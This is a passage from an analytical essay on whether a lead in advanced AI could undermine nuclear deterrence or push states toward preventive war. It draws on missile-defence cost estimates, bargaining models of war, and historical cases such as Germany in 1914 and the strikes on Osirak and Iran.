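These figures assume that failures are unrelated, but many failures in a real attack would have the same cause. If the attacker's software misclassified one dummy launcher as real, it would probably make the same mistake everywhere. If all the defender's launch orders went through one faulty system, none of its missiles would launch. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying every weapon and a 10 percent chance of destroying only half, which would leave 100. Each target still has a 95 percent chance of destruction, and ten weapons still survive on average, but the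 attacker's chance of complete success is now 90 percent.

A government cannot find out which of these gambles it faces by testing single missiles, because such tests show how often a missile misses but not whether the enemy has a way to fool every sensor at once.

### The case that a lead could defeat deterrence

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, says a state could take away a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all the rival's weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire them, or shooting down the missiles after launch.

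In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear rival, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped 99 percent of some 300 drones and missiles. But most of those weapons were slow drones and cruise missiles, Israel and its allies had days of warning, and the same interception rate against 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through.

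Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) considers much less capable AI. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. In Pimpale's scenario, set in the mid-2030s, AI does most programming and office work but need not be superintelligent. It matters because it greatly lowers the cost of known but expensive technology, above all large networks of satellites. Some satellites would look for mobile launchers, and about 100,000 others would carry interceptors. Pimpale estimates that a country could build all this within two to five years of gaining a large enough lead in AI.

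The argument depends on where nuclear forces are in peacetime. Most missiles, bombers and submarines are then at known bases and only a few submarines are hidden at sea, so an attacker striking by surprise would have to search for far fewer targets than one striking during a crisis. Pimpale considers missile defence essential because even a good first strike would probably miss some weapons. The analysis covers whether such an attack is technically feasible, not whether a government would order it. It is qualitative because much of the relevant information is secret.

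The Cold War is a partial precedent. According to Pimpale, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and a secret American study in 1983 found that a new missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Nuclear forces may therefore have been more vulnerable at times than most people believed. But the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union still had mobile missiles and could have fired its silo missiles before the American warheads landed.

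### Finding what is hidden

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so searchers rely mainly on sound. A modern submarine is quieter than the ocean, and Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither detected the other. AI might pick out a faint trace by combining data from thousands of sensors and underwater drones. But the searcher would then have to track every submarine at once, across tens of millions of square miles.

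A state could hide its submarines with decoys that play recordings of their sound, or with noise that drowns it out. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels couldn't follow. The submarines would be easier to find in a lake, so this would help only against attackers that have to get close.

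AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Satellites already collect more pictures than people can examine, and China shows its launchers in parades, so a state would have plenty of images to train a model on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area it would need to search or attack. But the countermeasures are cheap. Soldiers can hang nets over roads, dig tunnels, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, the defender could also disable satellites to open gaps in coverage, though the other side might take that as the start of a war.

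Attacks on command systems don't require ocean sensors or new factories. Some command bunkers are too deep for any weapon to reach, but the people inside still have to communicate with forces outside. Fearon expects governments to respond by separating command systems more strictly from other networks and using codes printed on paper. He adds that an attack would probably disable the nuclear weapons only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before its technicians restored contact.

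Software may still open the most dangerous gap, because the rival might not notice it. Winter-Levy argues that a state could get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, with no outward sign that it had improved. Everyone would see an ocean full of new sensors, so rivals would have time to respond.

### What a missile shield would cost

The United States now has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles. If the interceptors failed independently, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping any one missile and about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11.

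President Trump wants to replace this small system with a national shield called Golden Dome. He said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion, and the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, later raised the estimate to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system like the one Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

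Most of that money would go on interceptors in space. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that all 7,800 could engage only ten missiles at once. They would circle the Earth in low orbits, so only a few would be near any launch site at any moment. Air resistance would also pull them down, and they would need replacing after about five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Guetlein told Congress that the final design might leave out the interceptors because of their cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

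These figures depend on design choices that the Pentagon has not published. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors the system would need. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated a cost of $3.6 trillion, according to Responsible Statecraft. He suspects that the government is not building what Trump's order described.

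CBO expects that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm such a system. But its space interceptors could engage ten missiles at once, the same number expected to survive the 95 percent strike above. A rival therefore has reason to fear the system, because it might stop much of what was left after a first strike.

Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles at once if CBO's ratio of interceptors to missiles held. At CBO's prices, they would cost roughly $9 trillion over 20 years, or $460 billion a year, which is nearly half of current American military spending. If AI made them ten times cheaper, they would cost $46 billion a year. Pimpale's claim that a superpower could afford them therefore depends on a very large price drop.

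### When one side's factories grow faster

The space interceptors in CBO's estimate cost more than $70 billion for each missile they could engage at once. America's new Sentinel missiles, which are far over budget, cost about $200 million each, including silos and command centres. By this rough comparison, countering an additional missile costs about 350 times as much as adding it.

If both sides' factories grew equally fast and made interceptors and missiles cheaper by the same factor, that ratio would not change, and the rival could overwhelm the shield at little expense. Even a leader with 16 times the rival's output could not add interceptors fast enough to match the rival's missiles if both spent the same share of their output on them. But if only the leader's industry improved and its interceptors became 25 times cheaper, the ratio would fall to 14, and the leader could add interceptors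 faster than its rival added missiles.

The rival might also lack material for warheads. Korda notes that China cannot yet produce large quantities of plutonium, though new reactors could change that. Decoys need no warhead material, so they would be a quicker response than building more warheads.

| Leader's measure | Rival's countermeasure | Both sides' factories grow fast | Only the leader's do |
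|---|---|---|---|
| Space interceptors | More missiles and decoys | Rival stays ahead cheaply | Leader could win if interceptors become much cheaper |
| Ocean sensors | Decoys, quieter submarines, protected waters | Uncertain, but both can build in bulk | Leader's best chance, since submarines take years to build |
| Tracking mobile launchers | Nets, tunnels, dummy launchers | Rival probably stays ahead | Leader gains, but simple measures take only weeks or months |
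| Attacks on command networks | Isolated systems and paper codes | Factories matter little | Factories matter little; early preparation matters most |

Even a cheap countermeasure is useless if it arrives too late. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress gives the leader new capabilities faster than rivals adapt. If it does, a rival could be vulnerable for a year or two, even if it would eventually have found a countermeasure. Pimpale expects the leader to keep this advantage, because its better AI could also design responses to each countermeasure.

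That seems most plausible for complicated technical contests, such as jamming and detecting decoys, and less plausible for nets and tunnels, which need no advanced research. A rival could also change how it delivers its weapons. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, partly because it worries about American missile defences. SIPRI reports that Russia claimed a successful 14,000-kilometre flight for Burevestnik in 2025, after several failures. Fearon adds that a desperate state might hide nuclear weapons inside its enemy's territory in advance, so even a perfect missile shield would not make it safe to attack that state.

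### An attack nobody can rehearse

Fearon mainly argues that no leader could know the strike would work. Sensors, missiles, software and people would have to carry out thousands of steps, many of them simultaneously, against an enemy trying to deceive them. A state can practise each step but not the whole attack on the real target. AI could run better simulations, but people would have little way to tell whether its predictions were right.

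Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the system, trust that China had not deceived it, and order an attack with hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to attack the Soviet Union, even though it had far less reason to fear retaliation then.

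Some of this uncertainty could shrink with time. A state that secretly followed its rival's submarines for several years could check its predictions each time one returned to port. It could also test its interceptors against its own missiles. But it still would not know how the rival's forces would behave once an attack began, or what the rival had kept hidden until then.

Fearon grants that an AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat his argument. He objects to debating AI with unlimited powers, since no policy could protect anyone from it. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how far technology might advance within the laws of physics. His argument is strongest for the first years of a takeoff, when rivals could see the sensors and interceptors the leader was still building, and weaker when the leader is many years ahead of a rival that has done little to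 protect its forces.

A leader might also accept some retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, and most governments would probably agree. But Pimpale suggests that an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might tolerate losing a city or two. Such a government could decide to attack even if it were far from certain that it could prevent all retaliation.

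### How fear could make deterrence less safe

A government may act on its fear of a disarming strike even if such a strike is impossible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

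Most governments would first try to make their weapons harder to destroy, perhaps by sending mobile launchers and submarines out of their bases. Dispersal would defeat the peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale describes, but it would put nuclear weapons on public roads, where accidents and theft are more likely. The other side might also see dispersal as preparation for an attack.

A state that fears losing contact with its forces can give officers permission to fire without further orders, or it could automate the decision. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed the leadership, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that were falling behind. Both methods make an attack on the leadership less useful, but an officer's mistake or a software fault could then start a nuclear war.

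The quickest remedy is launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This lets a state use silo missiles that a surprise attack would otherwise destroy, but its leaders have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

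China is moving in this direction. According to the Pentagon report that Korda examined, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, and ground radars can probably confirm the warning. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China may now occasionally keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

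These changes could come long before an industrial explosion gave any state a working missile shield. The Congressional Budget Office has warned that deploying Golden Dome, the American system, could itself change adversaries' behavior (Chomsky, *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost $1.2 trillion*). Rivals have to plan for what the system might become, because new silos and submarines take years to build.

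### States without nuclear protection

About 150 countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has promised to defend them with its own. A wide gap in conventional forces could decide whether these countries survive as independent states. Fearon expects early users of AI to gain the most in wars against non-nuclear opponents. He cites Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it take territory in Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces in 2020.

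He also guesses that AI would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to move and better sensors would make moving troops easier to hit. That would help a non-nuclear state only if it could get similar technology. A poor country facing an automated army might have to rely on difficult terrain, guerrilla resistance or a rival power's interest in keeping it independent.

Countries with a nuclear ally are safer, but only if the ally is willing to risk its own cities for them. The ally's promise to defend them could become more credible if the ally had a good missile shield, and less credible if its enemy had one. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other European countries showed interest in 2025 in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads.

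Some unprotected states might build their own nuclear weapons. Even a small arsenal could offset a very large conventional disadvantage, and AI might help with parts of the design. But these states would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which usually takes years to produce in plants that satellites and inspectors may detect. A state that started only after a rapid takeoff began might be far behind before it had a single bomb, and its enemies would have a reason to attack before it finished.

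## Would rapid growth give states a reason to strike or rearm first?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that the war would have produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions, and asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. One reason is that each knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state may turn down a bargain that currently suits it because nothing will stop the other side from breaking it later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

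### A promise that nobody can enforce

A state that is stronger today but expects to be weaker next year may have a reason to attack now, even if its rival offers generous terms and promises to keep to them. Next year the rival could demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promise. The declining state foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage, even if neither government is aggressive or has misjudged the other.

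Powell's condition for war compares two quantities, and a simplified version needs only four symbols. V is the value of everything in dispute, added up over the future. W is what the declining state can expect to gain by fighting now. R₁ and R₂ are what the rising state can expect to gain by fighting now and next year. Next year the rising state will not settle for less than R₂, so the declining state cannot count on keeping more than V − R₂. It does better to fight now if W is larger than that, which is the same as

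R₂ − R₁ > V − (W + R₁)

The left side is the shift in power over the year. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, meaning everything a war would destroy. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. (Powell also discounts future gains, which matters little if a year is short compared with the future at stake.)

In the table, V is 100. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, and the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed.

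| Case | Declining state's chance of winning next year | War destroys | Shift in power | Surplus from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shift | 55% | 20 | 4 | 20 | Bargain |
| Fast shift | 20% | 20 | 32 | 20 | War |
| Fast shift, nuclear war | 20% | 90 | 4 | 90 | Bargain |

In the fast case, the declining state can expect 48 from a war now (60 percent of the remaining 80). If it waits, it can expect at most 36, because the rising state could win 64 by force next year. No offer today can close that gap, because the rising state would later take back what it had offered.

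Eight slow years would bring the declining state down to the same 20 percent as one fast year. But each slow step is worth only 4, and the rising state can make up for that out of the 20 saved by avoiding war. China's economic rise since 1980 was a very large shift spread over more than forty years, and nobody fought a war to stop it. A rapid takeoff would produce a shift of that size in a few years or less.

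How much a war would destroy matters just as much. If it would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state's chance of winning has to drop by more than 25 percentage points in one year before that state prefers to fight. If it would destroy half or more, no drop is large enough. The commitment problem should therefore almost never lead to all-out war between two nuclear powers, as long as both expect to keep their weapons usable.

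### If the weaker side expects to lose its deterrent

The nuclear case in the table assumes that a war next year would do as much damage as a war now. During a takeoff, the lagging state might instead expect its rival to be able to disarm it by next year. If the leader could then take 90 of the 100 almost without a fight, the lagging state would still prefer the remaining 10 to the 6 it could expect from a nuclear war today. But it might try something smaller, such as bombing or sabotaging the leader's data centres, and hope that the fighting stopped there.

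Suppose a successful limited strike would stop the leader's programme and let the lagging state keep 50, while escalation to nuclear war would leave it with 6. The lagging state would then gain from striking even if it thought escalation was 85 percent likely. The numbers are invented, and a strike might also fail without escalating, but the example illustrates that nuclear weapons discourage a desperate gamble much less once their owner expects them to become useless.

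A leading state has less reason to start a war, at least while its lead is growing. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in the standard models a rising state should keep the peace so that it can continue rising. But this rule has had very destructive exceptions. Monteiro and Debs point to Germany and Japan, which went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising.

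### What uncertainty changes

In Powell's model, the rising state grows stronger regardless of what it chooses. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro let the rising state choose whether to invest in more power. If the investment would cause a large shift in power and the rival can see the investment, the rival can threaten to attack. The rising state then gains nothing by investing, so it does not invest, and neither the shift nor a war occurs.

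War becomes possible when the rival cannot clearly see whether the rising state is arming. The rising state may then try to finish arming in secret. The rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion, sometimes against a state that has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government justified by citing weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

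An industrial explosion would be hard to hide, since factories, mines and power stations show up in satellite pictures. An intelligence explosion might leave few traces, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether the AI running in it is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. The openness that Debs and Monteiro find reassuring also helps only if the threat to attack is believable, which it often is not between nuclear powers.

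### Gradual and abrupt advantages

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two hypothetical nations. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly level. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI programme or wait.

If more computing power improves AI gradually, the lagging nation loses by attacking and can live with the result of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may leave the lagging nation worse off than a war would. Pruet and colleagues think a government that expects to have time to respond is less likely to strike, even if it is behind. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, in which systems become extraordinarily good at a few things, such as breaking into computers, but stay ordinary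 at the rest.

They write that game theory can formalize this reasoning, but they cite a general survey of the field instead of building their own model. Their story also leaves out the possibility of catching up, which makes an attack look more attractive than it would to a country in China's position, whose best models are about seven months behind.

### Are the reasons for racing also reasons to expect war?

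Some Americans want a national project to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind this proposal count against it. Its advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even overcoming nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If China's government thought this way, it would see an American project as a threat to the country's existence and have reason to attack before the project succeeded.

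Such an attack would probably be limited. Katzke and Futerman mention cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, and even small nuclear weapons. The attacker would be betting that the United States would not retaliate with full force.

They see three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war.

1. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing either, and the main reason to hurry would be gone.
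2. It might hide its progress. They doubt this, because a project on that scale needs chips, electricity and researchers, all of which foreign intelligence services can watch.
3. Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. The race would then be close, and the leader could not afford to slow down for safety.

A state that wants a large lead has to keep rival spies from stealing its models, or its rivals will keep up. But rivals that cannot steal the models may decide that force is the only way left to stop it. Tight security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

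This argument is effective against anyone who confidently holds both assumptions, but many people are less sure of them. A government might see a 20 percent chance that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, which would justify spending heavily on AI but hardly justify bombing a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do, because players in a game risk nothing by going to war.

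They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should score 2 and the other 0. (The paper prints these last two figures the wrong way round, contradicting its own explanation.) With the corrected scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

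That result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9.9, because a sole winner could dominate the world at little risk to itself, a state would need to be more than 90 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman give winning a low value because they think the winner might lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to the few people who commanded the AI. A government less worried about those dangers would need much stronger assurance that its rival would hold back.

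### Grounds for doubt

Rendall and colleagues accept that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. But they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. They support this view by citing *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

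Disbelief would keep many leaders from acting. Nobody has seen superintelligence, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to prevent. But this disbelief is already weakening. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI "wins". An evident intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories would weaken disbelief further.

An attacker would also struggle to choose its targets. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it destroyed something Iraq could not replace for years. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the finished model fits on a small stack of hard drives, and the developer probably keeps copies elsewhere. The United States has many large data centres and rents others abroad. A strike that missed a few might only persuade the leading state to put its AI to military use sooner. Chip factories are better targets because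 they are few and slow to rebuild, and the most important are in Taiwan. A war there would stop the supply of new chips to American companies even if no missile landed in the United States, though China relies on chips from the same factories. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Fear of nuclear retaliation is the strongest restraint on striking first, but governments have sometimes accepted that risk. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and prepared to invade it because Soviet missiles there would have changed the balance of power. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But his officials could see the missiles in photographs, which made them a far more definite threat than a rival's progress in software.

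Finally, a state that expects to catch up is better off waiting than going to war. If China's leaders think they will match today's best American models by next summer, they risk far more by attacking than by waiting. Spying, purchases and rented computers make waiting more attractive because they help a state catch up. This restraint would fail if the leading state's progress sped up so much that a seven-month lag amounted to several doublings of military power, because the leading state could then use its advantage before its rival closed the gap.

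### Germany in 1914

Most wars have several causes, so history can show only whether fear of decline was one of them. The best-known case is Germany's decision to go to war in 1914. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the states that start great wars are usually still the strongest militarily but expect a deep decline they cannot reverse.

Copeland argues that Germany's leaders feared Russia, which had about two and a half times as many people and was industrialising fast. In 1914 Russia adopted a plan to make its peacetime army roughly 40 percent larger by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring those troops to the German border faster. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should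 fight while it still had a chance of winning.

Other historians doubt that Germany planned the war so deliberately. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments. German leaders may have hoped that Russia would stand aside while Austria-Hungary defeated Serbia. Even if so, their fear of a stronger Russia helps explain why they were willing to risk a larger war.

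The shift they feared was slow compared with a rapid takeoff. An army that grows by 40 percent in three years takes about six years to double. By Powell's condition, a shift that slow should lead to war only if leaders expect their losses to be small. In 1914 the likely losses seemed small because many of the officers and ministers who chose war expected to win quickly. Governments act on the losses they expect, and those expectations can be as badly wrong as Germany's, which lost about two million soldiers, its monarchy and its empire.

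### China's bomb, Osirak and Iran

The late-1940s debate in Washington over preventive war resumed when China started work on a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed this second debate from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

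Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, since the United States could do China far more damage in return, and that bombing would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month. The United States could have struck without fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation, but its officials expected the bomb to shift the balance only slightly and saw little reason to start a war to prevent that.

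Israel judged a similar problem differently. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The government wanted to strike before Iraq fuelled the reactor, because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over the city. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which such timing is common. In that model, the estimated time until a weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does.

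The raid may have done more harm than good. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a much larger secret programme. Inspectors learned how far that programme had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Iran shows how hard it is to eliminate a nuclear programme from the air. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists in June 2025, and on 22 June the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two underground enrichment plants. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. Afterwards, international inspectors could not say where it was. Early American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed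 the programme ranged from months to about two years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026.

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

The table lists the main attacks on the nuclear facilities of states that had no finished bomb.

| Target | Attacker | Years | Part of a war already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and occupied Norway | Britain, the United States and Norwegian commandos | 1942 to 1945 | Yes |
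| Japan | United States | 1945 | Yes |
| Iraq | Iran | 1980 | Yes |
| Iraq | Israel | 1981 | No |
| Iran | Iraq | 1984 to 1988 | Yes |
| Iraq | United States and allies | 1991 | Yes |
| Syria | Israel | 2007 | No |
| Iran | Israel and the United States | 2025 and 2026 | No |

Lists of states that have explored or pursued nuclear weapons, such as Philipp Bleek's, include about thirty. Five of these, or one in six, appear in the table as targets. Leaving out wars that had already begun for other reasons reduces the count to three (Iraq, Syria and Iran), or one in ten. Ten states built nuclear weapons without a rival first bombing their programmes, although governments seriously considered attacking several, including China's, Pakistan's and North Korea's.

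*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans for such attacks, from 1941 to 2000. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. The United States would see at least two of these conditions in China.

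This record is a weak guide to AI. Every target in the table was much weaker than at least one of its attackers or was already fighting a war for survival, and none could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That suggests a rate of attack well below one in ten for a contest between nuclear powers. But nobody thought that an Iraqi or Syrian bomb would let its owner rule the world. A government that believed this about a rival's AI would accept greater risks, and no past case shows how much greater.

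### When the rivals start level

The discussion so far has assumed that one state is ahead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a 1997 conference on molecular manufacturing, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that self-copying machines, or any arms industry fully automated by AI, would make rough equality between rivals unstable, even though neither would start with an advantage to use or a decline to fear.

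He starts from the large gap between the weapons a state has and those it could quickly make. He thought that even in the Cold War, each superpower could probably have made nuclear weapons several times faster without crippling its economy. With self-copying factories the gap would be far larger, because a state could multiply its arsenal at almost no cost whenever it chose. Each rival would know that the other could do the same.

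Rapid growth would make it dangerous to start building weapons late. Gubrud imagined machines that copied themselves in about 15 minutes and an arms build-up that used up all available materials within a day or so. Each generation of copies that a state fell behind would double its rival's numerical advantage, and he thought even a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. Each state would therefore want to start first, preferably in secret, and would suspect the other of having done so.

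The build-up would also bring the two forces close together. Small armed machines would fill the oceans and nearby space, which neither state owns. As their numbers grew, the distance between opposing machines would shrink, and each could hit its nearest enemy sooner. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other's force before the other side could react.

Powell's condition applies here too. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), following Powell, explain that a first-strike advantage works like a large, rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back gives the advantage to its enemy. Suppose two equal states have 100 at stake and a war would destroy 20 of it. If whoever strikes first has a 60 percent chance of winning, each can expect 48 from striking (60 percent of the remaining 80), so they can still agree to keep 50 each. If the chance is 80 percent, each can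 expect 64, and no division of 100 can give both states that much.

Gubrud expected one rival to have faster machines or more territory than the other. The weaker state might start its build-up early and in secret, then feel forced to use its advantage before losing it. An established power that saw a newcomer building up quickly might attack to stop it.

### How much a late start would cost

The strength of this argument depends on how long a state takes to notice and respond to its rival's build-up, compared with how long the build-up takes to double. The table shows the advantage a head start gives if both sides then grow at the same rate.

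| Doubling time | Reply one hour late | Reply one month late | Reply six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 times | limited only by materials | limited only by materials |
| 1 month | none | 2 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | none | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |

With Gubrud's machines, a delay of an hour could lose a war. With ordinary automated factories that double once a year, a government that took a month to notice and respond would be 6 percent behind, and it could catch up by shifting a little more of its output to weapons. Rough equality would then be about as stable as it was in the Cold War. The pressure to start first becomes severe when output doubles in weeks or a few months, and Binder's highest growth estimates for automated industry come close to doubling every few months.

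A state with a large civilian industry could also gain a military advantage without any growth, by switching existing factories to weapons. American carmakers needed many months to do this in 1942. If robots and flexible machine tools cut that to a week, a rival would have to monitor what civilian factories were making as well as how many there were.

Gubrud doubted parts of his own case. He thought it unlikely that any state would gain a decisive lead, since several would probably reach molecular manufacturing at about the same time. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were highly refined, and a state that felt threatened could enlarge its arsenal. If nuclear war destroyed 90 of the 100 at stake, even a certain victory would be worth only 10, so two equal states could always find a better bargain. He worried that a very large and tense confrontation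 might start a war through accident or panic, which can happen even when both states would gain more from a bargain.

### Trade, wealth and the gain from conquest

Molecular manufacturing might also remove a reason for keeping the peace. Mike Treder, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that fear of nuclear destruction and countries' dependence on each other's goods had prevented a third world war. If every country could make what it needed from local materials and sunlight, he wrote, it would have less reason to stay on good terms with its trading partners.

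Treder added that rivals would find such weapons harder to track than nuclear ones, which require large, recognisable plants. A government would have little idea how many weapons its neighbour could make by the following week. He thought this ignorance might make governments cautious, but could also tempt them to strike first.

Trade does not reliably prevent war. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914. Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while governments expect the trade to continue. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until 1941, and when Washington cut off the supply, Japan's leaders chose to attack before their reserves ran out. By this reasoning, the dangerous time would come before countries could make everything they needed at home, while they still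 depended on each other's chips and minerals but expected to lose access to them.

Growth could also make war less attractive. Rendall and colleagues note that rapid growth might ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. Suppose two states each have half the world's output, and each doubles its output every year. A state could double its output by conquering the other without damaging it, but it would gain the same amount by staying at peace for a year, without the risks of war.

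Past experience partly supports this. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke found that richer neighbours fought less over territory. Wealth also gave states the means to fight farther from home, over policy and influence.

The argument is weaker for the commitment problem, in which a state strikes because it expects to be conquered. Such a state is not after its rival's factories, and it will not feel safer because both countries are rich. The argument also weakens once land, energy and metals run short, because a state can then no longer double its output by waiting a year, and taking its rival's share becomes worthwhile again. Gubrud expected the most serious disputes to be over resources that nobody yet owned in the oceans, Antarctica and space, because new machines would make them valuable before any treaty had divided them.

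### Does it help to know the rival's strength?

Gubrud and Treder both thought that secrecy would add to the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a related idea with a mathematical model of two states racing to build a powerful and risky technology. Each state has a certain research ability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works without a disaster, which here means an accident that harms everyone, such as an escaped germ, and not a war.

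One quantity in the model is how decisive the race is. A small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory in a decisive race, but luck matters more when the race is less decisive. Another quantity is enmity, the share of the prize's value that a state loses if its rival wins and uses the technology safely.

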